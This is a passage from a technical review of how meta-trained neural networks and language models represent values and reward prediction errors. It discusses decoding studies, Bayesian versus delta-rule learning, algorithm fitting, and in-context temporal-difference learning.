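The snack-choice agents of Chen and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence of separate values for each option, because the posterior means decoded from them are the snacks' expected payoffs. Chen and colleagues also trained agents to choose between two pictures in a task adapted from a macaque experiment, and fitted a classifier to identify value categories from the hidden state at each moment. The classifier's output alternated between the values of the two options, as it did for recordings from the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. The alternation was slower when the chosen option had a high value and faster when the rejected option did. It was also more frequent on trials that ended in the wrong choice.

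These patterns link the decoded values to how hard the choice was, and a simple readout of the final choice would not show that link. However, the agent receives a sample of an option's value each time it attends to that option, so some of the alternation could come from its latest input rather than from a stored estimate.

In the planning task, Chen and colleagues examined the policy's scores for each move, which the softmax converts into action probabilities. The score for a location rose mainly when the reward found just beyond it was better than the alternative branch. An exact calculation of long-run value also takes the better of the two branches. This is evidence about long-run value in the policy itself and does not depend on a decoder, although the agent made errors with bad branches. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied a different architecture, a meta-trained transformer that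 navigates to a goal. Decoding was more accurate when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance than when they defined it by the moves actually available.

Chen and colleagues gave all their agents a critic that read the same hidden state as the policy. Tuzsus and colleagues trained some meta-learners without a critic, but they analysed hidden units only in their best design, which had a critic. Neither study can therefore show how much value information the hidden state would contain if only the policy were trained. Duan and colleagues usually used a separate network for the critic, so their agents would suit such an experiment.

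Decoding expected payoffs from such an agent would not be surprising, since it needs a belief about the arms to explore well. Testing at the last pull would be more revealing, because the policy then needs only information about which arm is better. Whether both arms pay 0.2 or both pay 0.8 doesn't affect the best choice, but a shared critic would still need that distinction to predict the final reward. If the distinction were much easier to decode in agents with a shared critic than in agents without one, the critic's training would be the likely source.

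## Signals that look like reward prediction errors

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually correct their value estimates with the temporal-difference error, another name for the reward prediction error $\delta_t$ defined earlier. It equals the reward received plus the discounted next value, minus the value predicted before. Q-learning and similar algorithms add a fraction of this error to the old estimate after every step. In neuroscience, the standard theory holds that brief changes in dopamine release signal this error to the rest of the brain. If a recurrent meta-learner calculated such errors in its activations and used them to correct its own value estimates, it would be running a reinforcement learning algorithm with its weights fixed. Researchers have reported dopamine-like errors from these agents, but what we can conclude from them depends on where they are calculated.

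### Where a prediction error can arise

The errors that drive the outer loop come from the training program, outside the network. After training, researchers can still apply the error formula to recorded rewards and critic outputs. This gives a plausible series of errors, but no part of the agent receives them.

Designers can also supply the error to the network as an input, as Wang and colleagues did in one variant of their 2018 agent. A decoder would then find the error in the activations because it was in the input.

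A reward prediction error bears directly on whether the network has its own learning rule only if the network computes the error in its activations rather than being given it. The usual agent has the information it needs to do this, since its hidden state contains the old prediction and the reward arrives as an input one step later. To have a learning rule, the network would also have to use the error to change its later estimates.

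Simpler signals are easy to mistake for reward prediction errors. Suppose researchers record random pulls of arms whose payoff probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and calculate each error as the reward minus the arm's true payoff probability. A unit that only copied the latest reward would have a correlation of 0.82 with those errors. A real error signal must also depend on the prediction, so it should respond less to a win on an arm valued at 0.9 than to a win on one valued at 0.2.

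The term is also confusing because it has two meanings, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) distinguishes. An explicit error is a target, built from the reward and the next prediction, minus the current prediction. An implicit error is the difference between successive predictions. An observer can calculate an implicit error for any system whose predictions change, even if the system never compares a prediction with a reward. So a decoded value that rises after good news and falls after bad news is not evidence that the network calculates an error.

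### Inferred value in a reversal task

In the third simulation of their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues copied an experiment in which Bromberg-Martin and colleagues had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. Each trial has four steps: the agent looks at a central point, sees one of two cues, responds left or right as the cue requires, and receives the outcome. A correct response earns a reward of 1 if the cue is the currently rewarded one and 0 otherwise. An invalid response earns a reward of −1. The rewarded cue stays the same for five trials, then switches with probability 0.5, without any signal.

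No reward has arrived when the cue appears, so the error at that moment is just the change in the critic's prediction. Suppose both cues are equally likely to appear, and recently the left cue has been followed by a reward of 1 and the right cue by none. If we count only the current trial and ignore the discount, the agent should expect a reward of 0.5 before it sees the cue. The left cue raises this to 1, an error of +0.5, and the right cue lowers it to 0, an error of −0.5.

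Now the cues swap roles, and the agent sees the left cue go unrewarded. On the next trial, the right cue appears. A learner that values each cue only from that cue's own past rewards still values the right cue at 0, so its error lies between −0.5 and 0, depending on how far the last trial lowered its value for the left cue. A learner that knows exactly one cue is rewarded at a time has an error of +0.5.

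The trained agent's reward prediction errors followed the inferred value. One unrewarded trial with one cue was enough to reverse the error for the other cue. In the monkeys, dopamine neurons also responded to inferred changes, though less strongly than to changes the animal had experienced directly. The agent's errors did not show this difference.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the network's activations along their two main directions of variation. At the start of each trial, the hidden states clustered by which cue was currently rewarded, and later in the trial they also separated by the chosen action. After a reversal, the states moved abruptly to the other cluster. The plot comes from one trained network, and the others gave very similar results.

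Their explanation is that the critic computes the prediction in the formula from the hidden state. Training makes the hidden state encode how the task works, and this information reaches the dopamine-like errors through the critic. These are therefore the outer loop's errors, calculated with a well-informed prediction. They do not show that anything in the network subtracts a prediction from a reward.

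The design of the task supports this reading. The correct response to each cue is always the same, so only the critic, which predicts reward, needs information about which cue is currently rewarded. The clusters may therefore exist mainly because the policy and critic share a hidden layer.

### The two-step task

The fourth simulation used the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by reward, while a model-based learner also uses knowledge of where each action leads.

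In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the agent first chooses left or right. Left leads to state $S_1$ with probability 0.8 and to $S_2$ with probability 0.2, and right reverses these probabilities. One of the two states gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The two states have a 2.5 percent chance of swapping these reward probabilities at the start of every trial. The agent can see which state it has reached, but not which one is currently more likely to give a reward.

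Trials with an uncommon transition are the informative ones. Suppose the agent does not know which state is better, chooses left, lands in $S_2$ and receives a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again. But the reward is evidence that $S_2$ is the better state, and right leads there more often. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $S_2$ is better rises from 0.5 to 0.9, or 0.88 after allowing for a possible switch. The expected reward on the next trial is then 0.68 for right and 0.32 for left.

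| Transition on the last trial | Outcome | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Reward | Repeat the first choice | Repeat the first choice |
| Common | No reward | Change | Change |
| Uncommon | Reward | Repeat | Change |
| Uncommon | No reward | Change | Repeat |

Wang and colleagues trained eight networks for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials and then froze their weights. The networks' choices showed the same model-based pattern as rats' choices in this task. However, an agent that stored separate action values for each possible "better state" could choose in much the same way. The outer loop that trained the networks was model-free, so the trained behaviour differs in kind from the algorithm that produced it.

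To find out which kind of learner the agent's prediction errors resembled, they ran two reference algorithms on the same sequences of trials. The model-free algorithm, SARSA, keeps a value for each action in each state and corrects it with temporal-difference errors. The model-based algorithm keeps a belief $p(H)$ that $S_1$ is the better state, and updates it using the true structure of the task. On reaching $S_1$, it expects a reward of

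$$0.9\,p(H) + 0.1\,(1 - p(H))$$

The model-based errors explained 89 percent of the variance in the agent's errors ($r^2 = 0.89$). Because the two algorithms' errors overlap, Wang and colleagues then removed from the model-free errors everything that the model-based errors could account for. The remainder explained almost none of the variance in the agent's errors ($r^2 = 5.8 \times 10^{-7}$). The original model-free errors could still be correlated with the agent's, but only through their overlap with the model-based errors. Both figures come from 30 episodes played by one of the eight networks.

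Part of the first figure comes from the formula itself, because the same reward enters both the agent's error and the reference error when the outcome arrives. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would still reach an $r^2$ of 0.36 at that step, if the agent visited both states equally often and the reference algorithm knew the true probabilities. Errors on arrival in $S_1$ or $S_2$ are better evidence, because no reward has arrived yet and the error reflects only a change in prediction.

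As in the reversal task, the researchers calculated the agent's errors from the critic output. A high $r^2$ therefore shows that the critic's predictions resemble those of a learner with a correct belief about the task. It does not show that the hidden state contains an error signal, and the calculated errors have no effect on the agent at test. The closely fitting reference algorithm also infers which state is better by updating its belief with Bayes' rule, rather than learning this from its prediction errors.

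### Bayesian updating has the same form

Finding an error inside the activations would still leave open what kind of learner the network is. The simplest reinforcement learning update, known as the delta rule, moves an estimate $m$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

$$m' = m + \alpha\,(r - m)$$

Now take a Bayesian belief about a bandit arm, Beta($a$, $b$), whose mean is $m = a/(a+b)$. A reward $r$ of 1 or 0 adds $r$ to $a$ and $1-r$ to $b$, so the new mean is

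$$m' = \frac{a + r}{a + b + 1} = m + \frac{1}{a+b+1}\,(r - m)$$

This is a delta rule with a learning rate of $1/(a+b+1)$. Under the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), a reward gives an error of 0.5 and moves the mean by a third of that error, from 0.5 to 0.667. After ten pulls, the next outcome moves the mean by only one thirteenth of the error.

The match does not depend on the Beta distribution. For any prior over a fixed payoff probability $p$, with rewards of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

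$$m' = m + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}\,(r - m)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the current belief. In the earlier example with two possible bandits, one win raises the left arm's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.625, a quarter of the error. The normal beliefs in the snack-choice task also follow this form. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* accordingly describes a Bayesian learner with such beliefs as a variant of the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic delta rule from research on animal learning.

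A network can change its value estimates in proportion to a reward prediction error without calculating that error. Suppose it counts the successes and failures for each arm of a two-armed bandit, adding one to the appropriate count after each pull. The posterior mean for the pulled arm will then move in exact proportion to the error, and a decoder could still recover the error from the counts before and after the pull.

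### What would distinguish inference from a simple learning rule

*Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* contrasts a Bayesian learner, whose updates shrink as its uncertainty falls, with a Rescorla-Wagner learner, whose learning rate stays constant. To see which learner the network resembles, researchers could give it a surprise of the same size after two pulls and after fifty, and compare how far its value estimate moves.

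The order of outcomes also distinguishes a Bayesian learner from one that uses a delta rule with a constant rate. For an arm with a fixed reward probability, the Beta belief depends only on the counts of wins and losses, whereas the delta rule gives more weight to recent outcomes, as *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* explains. Suppose both learners start at 0.5 and the constant rate is one third, so they agree after the first outcome. After one win and one loss, the Bayesian learner's estimate is 0.5 in either order. The constant-rate learner's estimate is 0.444 if the loss came last and 0.556 if the win came last.

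Both tests can rule out a constant learning rate, but not reinforcement learning in general. An algorithm that averages all past rewards also has a falling rate and ignores their order. A Bayesian learner's rate does not always fall, either. When the environment can change, an almost ideal learner raises its rate after signs of a change, and *Functional brain network reconfiguration during learning in a dynamic environment* describes such a learner as a delta rule with an adaptive rate. A trained network's learning rate should be compared with the right rate for its task distribution at each point in the history, which is a more demanding test than checking whether the rate varies.

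Outcomes that also inform the agent about actions it did not take provide a sharper contrast. With linked arms, a failure on the left should raise the estimate for the right. A rule that corrects only the chosen arm leaves the right arm's estimate unchanged, whatever the learning rate. The reversal task has the same structure, so the inferred-value result does count as evidence against a learner that stores a separate value for each cue and updates only the value of the cue it has just seen.

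Researchers need to change an error signal to find out whether the network uses it. If the network adds the error to its estimate, increasing the signal after a pull should raise the estimate for that arm and make the network choose it more often later. If the network keeps counts and the error is a by-product, changing the signal should have no such effect. A positive result would still fit a Bayesian network that updates its means in the delta-rule form, so researchers would also need the tests above.

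### Error-like features in a language model

In the best-known attempt to find and change such a signal, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied the language model Llama 3 70B, a transformer trained to predict text. A transformer reads its whole prompt at each step instead of compressing the past into a recurrent hidden state. Llama also had no critic, so its training never directly required a value estimate.

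In the simplest task, the prompt describes a game in which the model chooses left or right and reaches an "apple" or an "orange", which earns no points. It then chooses again and receives points. Unlike in the two-step task above, the same choices always lead to the same results. Each run has 30 rounds, and choices in the first seven are random to help the model explore. The model with 70 billion weights often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion performed at about chance. Q-learning described the larger model's choices better than a rule that considers only immediate reward (a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864, where lower is better).

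The researchers then looked for reward prediction errors in the residual stream, a vector of 8,192 numbers that passes through the model's 80 blocks. Individual numbers often mix unrelated information, so they trained a sparse autoencoder for each block to separate it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds the vector from a set of features, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive. The researchers included games in which the points or the routes changed midway, since these produce large prediction errors. They ran a Q-learning algorithm on the same games and correlated its prediction errors with each feature.

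The best match was a feature in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. It rose and fell with the algorithm's error when the model reached an unexpected state or received an unexpected number of points. This correlation accounts for about a third of the variance, and choosing the highest value from a search over features in all 80 blocks biases it upward. The researchers had also averaged the algorithm's errors over the last four transitions, partly because this fitted the activations well.

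Before each choice, they then replaced the vector in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with this one feature set to zero. The model earned significantly fewer points, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature in that block with the lowest correlation did not make the choices less like Q-learning. When they instead fixed the error-like feature at −10, features in later blocks became less correlated with both Q-values and temporal-difference errors.

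So the feature affects behaviour, which a decoder could not show. It is less clear whether it works as an error signal. If it does, lowering it after an action should lower the value the model later assigns to that action. Demircan and colleagues report that the intervention weakened the correlations, but this would also happen if the feature carried some other information that the model needs to play. The comparison feature may also have been less active to begin with, in which case setting it to zero would change little.

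Two further tasks extend the result but make it harder to interpret. In the first, the model read the moves and rewards of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. Demircan and colleagues set four features to zero, each from a different block and correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agents' reward prediction errors. The model's predictions became significantly worse, while removing the comparison features had very little effect. However, the errors are those of the agents in the prompt, so the features could be part of how the model represents another learner, not part of its own learning.

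In the other task, which had no rewards, the model predicted the next word in a list generated by a random walk between 15 connected points. A temporal-difference learner can still be applied here, to predict how often the walk will visit each point. Features matched the errors of such a learner with a correlation of up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for simple surprise at the next word. Removing the best-matching feature reduced accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent; the best possible predictor would average 25 percent. An error-like feature can therefore arise and affect behaviour in a task without rewards.

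Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each task and did not trace how the model computes the features. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that standard sparse autoencoders capture the structure of a similar graph only partly, so they may miss the relevant signal or split it across features. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a transformer with suitable weights can carry out temporal-difference updates from one layer to the next, but a correlated feature does not establish that Llama does so.

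### A later search for "dopamine neurons"

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for temporal-difference errors in language models solving mathematics problems. They split each written solution into paragraphs. At each break, they had the model finish the solution several times and used the share of correct answers as the value. The error for a paragraph is the change in this value, so a paragraph that raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8 has an error of about +0.5.

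The researchers trained a small neural network to predict these errors from the activations, using only paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28 across all layers. Other cut-offs gave average correlations between 0.15 and 0.27. The predictions were about as accurate with only a small share of the units, which the researchers call dopamine neurons. The activation of one of these units peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

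Using the decoder to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each break, rather than choosing at random, raised average accuracy from 66.1 to 72.3 percent. This shows that the decoded information is useful to someone outside the model, but not that the model uses it.

Xu and colleagues mainly intervened on a different set of units, the "value neurons" that best predict success. Setting the top 1 percent of these to zero in a single layer cut accuracy from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37 percent, depending on the layer, while removing random units had little effect. In a larger model, removing the top 20 percent of value neurons also disrupted the pattern of a dopamine neuron in a later layer. But they call this evidence preliminary and note that the chosen units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. They do not report removing the dopamine neurons.

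The model also receives no reward while it writes a solution. The activity of a unit that responds to promising or mistaken steps could match the calculated error without correcting any value estimate. A bandit agent is better suited to testing for such a correction because it receives a reward after each pull and then chooses again between the same arms.

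## Which learning algorithm the activations carry out

A network whose estimates move in proportion to prediction errors could be running Q-learning, Bayesian inference or some procedure that nobody has described. To find out which, researchers fit several candidate algorithms to the network's choices, trial by trial. They then check whether the best-fitting candidate also predicts how the hidden states are arranged and how they change after each outcome.

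### Fitting candidates to choices

A candidate algorithm usually has a few adjustable settings, such as a learning rate and a number that controls how random its choices are. Researchers give it the network's own history of actions and rewards, and it returns a probability for each possible next action. They adjust the settings to minimise the negative log-likelihood per choice,

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \tau_t)$$

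where $a_t$ is the action the network took and $\tau_t$ is the history before it. A candidate with more settings can fit the same choices more closely without being a better description, so researchers score it on trials that they kept out of the fitting. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, divide the trials into ten blocks and hold out each block in turn.

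They also compare candidate algorithms that carry the same number of quantities from one trial to the next. In a two-armed bandit, a Q-learner carries two quantities, the value of each arm, while a Bayesian learner that knows exactly one arm is good carries only the probability that the left arm is the good one.

The method works only if the candidate algorithms behave differently enough on the task to be told apart. To check this, Ji-An and colleagues simulated reinforcement learners and Bayesian learners, fitted models to their choices, and confirmed that they could recover the algorithm that had produced those choices.

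A model can score well on average and still predict the wrong probabilities on individual trials. Suppose a network chooses left with probability 0.9 on half of the trials and 0.7 on the other half. A model that always predicts 0.8 captures none of this variation, but its average negative log-likelihood is 0.500, not much worse than the 0.468 of a model with exactly the right probabilities. Researchers can read a network's action probabilities directly and compare them with the model's on every trial, which they can't do with an animal because they see only its choices.

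### Learning rates that follow volatility

In their second simulation, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning rule to a trained network to show that it adapts its speed of learning. They copied an experiment that Behrens and colleagues had run with human players. The payoff probabilities of two arms always add to 1. In the stable half of each test episode, they stay at 0.25 and 0.75 for 100 trials. In the volatile half, they are 0.2 and 0.8 and swap between the arms every 25 trials. A good learner averages over many outcomes in the stable half and relies more on recent ones in the volatile half.

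Wang and colleagues trained the network on 40,000 episodes of 200 trials with varying volatility and froze its weights. They then fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model, the delta rule described earlier, to a sliding window of ten trials to see how the learning rate changed. The fitted rates were higher in the volatile blocks, as they were for the human players. As a control, they applied the same procedure to a simulated learner with a constant rate and recovered that rate without bias.

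The fitted rates were also orders of magnitude larger than the outer loop's learning rate of 0.00005, but the two kinds of rate measure different things. The inner rate is the fraction of a prediction error by which a reward estimate moves, while the outer rate multiplies a gradient to set how far the weights move. The difference in timescale is easier to interpret. The outer loop shaped the network over eight million trials, and the network then adjusts its learning within a single episode of 200 trials.

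A network's learning rate can change without the network storing a learning rate. The ideal Bayesian agent in this study has no learning-rate setting, but its behaviour follows the same pattern because it updates by Bayes' rule. In the volatile periods of training, one arm always pays, the other never does, and they swap with probability 0.2 after each trial. A learner that knows this and expects an arm to pay with probability 0.8 will lower its estimate to 0.2 after a loss. The error is 0.8 and the estimate changes by 0.6, so the learning rate is 0.75. In the stable periods, suppose the learner is 90 percent sure that an arm pays with probability 0.75 and not 0.25. A loss lowers its estimate from 0.7 to 0.625, a rate of only about 0.11.

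Wang and colleagues also found that 37 ± 1 percent of the LSTM units tracked volatility. Within each episode, they related each unit's activity to the true volatility, coded as 0 or 1, and counted the units with a statistically significant relationship after correcting for the number of units. But volatility changes only once in a test episode, at the halfway point, so the count could include units whose activity simply drifted slowly over time. A further analysis avoided this problem by comparing different episodes at the same trial, but it did not produce the 37 percent figure. The volatility decoder described at the start is better evidence in one respect, because Wang and colleagues tested it on held-out episodes.

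### Planning or inference in the two-step task

In the two-step task, each first choice usually leads to a particular one of two states, and one state is more likely to give a reward than the other. The choices and prediction errors that Wang and colleagues reported looked model-based, but two procedures could produce them. A model-based reinforcement learner keeps a value for each state, updates the value of the state it has just visited, and uses the transition probabilities to work out which first choice is better. A latent-state learner keeps a single belief about which state is currently better and updates it with Bayes' rule.

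Two short histories distinguish a latent-state learner from a model-based learner. In one, the agent gets a reward in $S_1$ twice. In the other, it gets a reward in $S_1$ and then no reward in $S_2$. With the payoffs of Wang and colleagues, a reward in $S_1$ and no reward in $S_2$ are equally strong evidence that $S_1$ is better, so the latent-state learner's belief that $S_1$ is better rises from 0.5 to 0.88 and then to 0.96 in both cases. The model-based learner in this comparison starts with values of 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.5.

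| History | Belief that $S_1$ is better | $V(S_1)$ | $V(S_2)$ | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in $S_1$, reward in $S_1$ | 0.96 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Reward in $S_1$, failure in $S_2$ | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The model-based learner prefers the action leading to $S_1$ more strongly after the second history than after the first, while the latent-state learner has the same preference after both.

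In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the two-stage task and fitted four families of algorithm to their action probabilities: model-free learners, learners that treat past rewards as cues, model-based learners and latent-state learners. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best, but only the latent-state model was consistent with the networks' action probabilities on individual trials. The match improved with training.

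This result agrees better with the 2018 study than the algorithms' names suggest, because the reference algorithm that Wang and colleagues called model-based is a latent-state learner under this classification.

Ji-An and Mattar found that the networks' hidden states formed groups according to the last second-stage state and the last reward. Within each group, the hidden states lay along a curve, and their position on it roughly corresponded to the network's action probabilities. A learner that stored only its belief, a single number, could place all its hidden states on one line. These networks also kept the details of the latest trial, and the researchers call the combination an "augmented" latent-state representation.

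Three years later, Ji-An and colleagues compared the dynamics directly. They summarised a learner's current preference by its logit, the logarithm of the ratio between the two action probabilities, and plotted how much it changes after each kind of outcome:

$$L(t) = \log \frac{P_t(A_1)}{P_t(A_2)}, \qquad \Delta L(t) = L(t+1) - L(t)$$

The shape of this plot, known as a phase portrait, depends on the learning rule. A delta rule makes its largest corrections when an outcome is most surprising, and the corrections shrink linearly as the surprise does. A Bayesian learner changes its belief less when its prior belief is strong. With the two-step payoffs above, a reward in $S_1$ raises the belief that $S_1$ is better by 0.38 if the belief was 0.5, by 0.49 if it was 0.25, and by only 0.20 if it was 0.03. If the logit is proportional to the difference in expected reward between the two actions,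 its changes follow the same curve.

The phase portrait of a trained meta-learner resembled that of a Bayesian learner with one changing quantity, rather than those of model-based reinforcement learners with one or two. Before training converged, the meta-learner's dynamics differed from those of all the known models.

Even the converged agent was not exactly Bayesian. A learner that carries only one belief must respond the same way whenever it has the same preference and sees the same outcome. The network's response varied, so its points formed several parallel curves instead of the Bayesian learner's single curve. Ji-An and colleagues attribute this "history effect" to the network's memory of past inputs, which distorts the inference. The effect is also behavioural evidence for Mikulik and colleagues' suspicion that such networks keep redundant distinctions between histories.

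The same analysis weakens the comparison between the networks and rats. Wang and colleagues had shown that both tend to repeat or change their first choice after the same kinds of trial. Ji-An and colleagues fitted very small recurrent networks to animals' choices to study the animals' dynamics. In several rats and mice, a reward after an uncommon transition pushed the animal towards indifference between the two actions, whereas a Bayesian learner would move towards the action that more often leads to the rewarded state. The meta-trained agent's dynamics also differed from the animals', so similar patterns of repeating and changing can come from different learning rules.

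### A transformer with an unfamiliar strategy

Fitting can only select an algorithm that researchers have thought to include. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan looked inside a network for the standard algorithms and concluded that it used none of them. The network was a three-layer transformer trained with supervised learning to name the best action, whereas the outer loop in RL² learns from reward. For each new maze, the transformer received a record of exploratory moves, each listing a location, an action, the next location and the reward, and then had to choose an action from a given location.

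The researchers used five-by-five grids and branching mazes, and gave every location an unfamiliar code in each test maze. In the grids, the network reached nearly the maximum return once its record contained one reward. Q-learning agents trained on the same records did worse.

In the grids, linear decoders predicted the value of the current location with high accuracy, and did even better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance. In the branching mazes, decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, so an agent that relied on them would have no reliable guidance over most of the maze. Accurate decoding in the grids was therefore poor evidence that the network chose actions by comparing values.

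The researchers next tested whether the network planned a path at the moment of choice, which would require information about the locations along it. They found that remembered moves near the current location and the goal contributed heavily to the decision, while those in between contributed little. The network also still chose correctly when they blocked its access to the intermediate moves during the decision.

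Further tests suggested that the network uses a different strategy for each kind of maze. In the grids, it seems to place all locations on an internal map, calculate the direction of the goal and move that way. It often took shortcuts through locations that were not in its record. In the branching mazes, moving back towards the root is the best action in most locations, and only 6 of the 127 locations in the test maze require a left or right turn towards the goal. The network appears to work backwards from the goal, marking the remembered moves that lie on the path between the root and the goal. To choose an action, it checks whether its current location appears in a marked move and heads for the root if it does not.

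The marking resembles planning that happens while the network reads the record, before it has to choose. The tests rule out a search through the path at the moment of choice, but not all use of a learned model of the maze. This strategy relies on the transformer's access to every remembered move, so a recurrent meta-learner may solve the same mazes differently.

### Updates that can be read from the weights

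Another line of work specifies a transformer's weights and proves which algorithm they carry out. The proofs in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* concern policy evaluation, in which the network predicts the value of a state under a fixed policy and chooses no actions. Each column of the network's input describes one transition, with a vector $\phi_i$ for the current state, the discounted vector $\gamma\phi_{i+1}$ for the next state, and the reward $R_{i+1}$. One extra column holds the state whose value the network must predict.

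With the right weights, each layer changes only the bottom row, which starts out holding the rewards. If $e_i$ is the bottom entry for transition $i$ and $l$ is the number of layers completed, the update for transition $j$ is

$$e_j^{(l+1)} = e_j^{(l)} + (\gamma\phi_{j+1} - \phi_j)^\top \sum_i e_i^{(l)}\phi_i$$

To see what this does, define $w_0 = 0$ and $w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i e_i^{(l)}\phi_i$. Then at every layer

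$$e_i^{(l)} = R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top\phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top\phi_i$$

This is the temporal-difference error for a learner that estimates the value of each state as $w_l^\top\phi$. The network holds these errors in its activations and uses them to correct its estimates once per layer. This follows from the weights, so no decoder is needed to establish it.

In a two-state example, state A gives no reward and leads to B, while B gives a reward of 1 and leads back to A. With a discount factor of 0.5, the true values are 0.667 for A and 1.333 for B.

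| Layers completed | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The paper proves that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of layers grows. It also proves that weights of this kind are a global minimum of the training loss, and earlier experiments found that training on randomly generated tasks converges to them. So training on value prediction alone can produce this temporal-difference algorithm.

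The proofs need strong assumptions. The network uses linear attention, which omits the softmax of an ordinary transformer. Each state has its own input unit, and the convergence proof assumes the network receives the exact transition probabilities. A loss can also have several global minima, so the proof does not rule out other algorithms that predict equally well.

Two papers from 2026 relax some of these assumptions. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the softmax. With it, an error in one state also changes the estimates for states with similar input vectors. The convergence proof assumes that the context includes every state and that similar states have limited influence on each other. With a discount factor of 0.9, each state must place more than 95 percent of its attention on visits to itself.

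*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) returns to linear attention but needs only a single layer. The network writes its latest estimate into its input and runs again, so each pass performs one update. It learns from a sampled sequence of states, without the true transition probabilities. The error shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each pass until it reaches a floor that depends on the sequence length. Like a recurrent network, the transformer reuses the same weights, but it can attend to every transition again on each pass.

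All three papers study networks that predict values for a policy that is not their own. The papers do not show that a bandit agent trained to maximise reward would develop the same updates, since such an agent also has to choose its own actions and decide when to explore.

### Imagined actions that change the hidden state

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, studied a recurrent meta-learner whose inner updates resemble a different algorithm, the policy gradient. The agent has 100 GRU units and learns to find a hidden goal in a four-by-four maze. Each time it reaches the goal, it receives a reward and restarts from a random location. The walls and goal stay the same during each 20-second episode.

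At each step the agent can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a sequence of up to eight moves (a rollout), which takes 120. During a rollout, it samples actions from its own policy and predicts where they would lead. The network then returns to the hidden state it had before the rollout and receives two extra inputs, the list of imagined actions and a signal for whether they reached the predicted goal. These inputs change its hidden state and therefore its policy. The researchers built in this option, but the agent had to learn when to use it and how to respond to the result.

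Rollouts made up about 30 percent of the trained agent's steps. To test their effect, Jensen and colleagues forced the agent to perform a set number of rollouts just after it first found the goal. The more rollouts it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to return to the goal. The improvement was much smaller when they set the feedback from the rollouts to zero, so it did not come mainly from the extra processing time.

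They also compared successful and unsuccessful rollouts from the same location and the same hidden state. A rollout that reached the predicted goal made the agent more likely to take the first imagined action, and one that missed it made the agent less likely to do so. Policy gradient algorithms, including the outer loop, change action probabilities in the same way. Normally they change the weights. In this agent the weights stay fixed, so the corresponding change would be to the hidden state $h$:

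$$\Delta h \propto (R_{\hat\tau} - b)\,\nabla_h \log P(\hat\tau)$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the imagined sequence, $R_{\hat\tau}$ measures how good it was, and $b$ is a baseline. The gradient $\nabla_h \log P(\hat\tau)$ is the direction in which moving the hidden state makes that sequence more likely fastest.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, initially 0, and the agent goes up with probability $1/(1+e^{-h})$. The agent imagines going up. The gradient of the log-probability of that action with respect to $h$ is 0.5. If success counts as 1, failure counts as 0 and the baseline is 0.5, a step size of 1 raises $h$ by 0.25 after an imagined success and lowers it by 0.25 after an imagined failure. The probability of going up becomes 0.56 after a success or 0.44 after a failure.

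For the real network, Jensen and colleagues measured the angle between the policy gradient for an imagined action and the direction in which the hidden state moved as the feedback became more favourable. They calculated the second direction by differentiating through the network, using regression to define "more favourable" as the combination of feedback inputs that best predicted how soon the agent would reach the goal. They kept only the three main dimensions along which the policy gradient varied. As a control, they gave the network a false input indicating that it had imagined a different action. In a 2023 version of the paper, they conclude that feedback from rollouts approximates policy gradient optimisation, and that this process arises naturally in the trained agent.

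Some alignment between the directions follows from the agent's behaviour, because any small change to the hidden state that makes an imagined action more likely must be at least partly along the gradient. Close alignment is stronger evidence, since many other directions would also raise the action's probability. But the comparison leaves out the size of the update and most dimensions of the hidden state, so it does not show that the agent carries out the full algorithm.

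As training continued, networks of every size also used rollouts less often and chose more of their moves immediately. Smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones. Training therefore shifted some of the computation from the moment of choice into the weights, as one would expect if the agent were gradually learning an amortized policy.

### A different algorithm and a different objective

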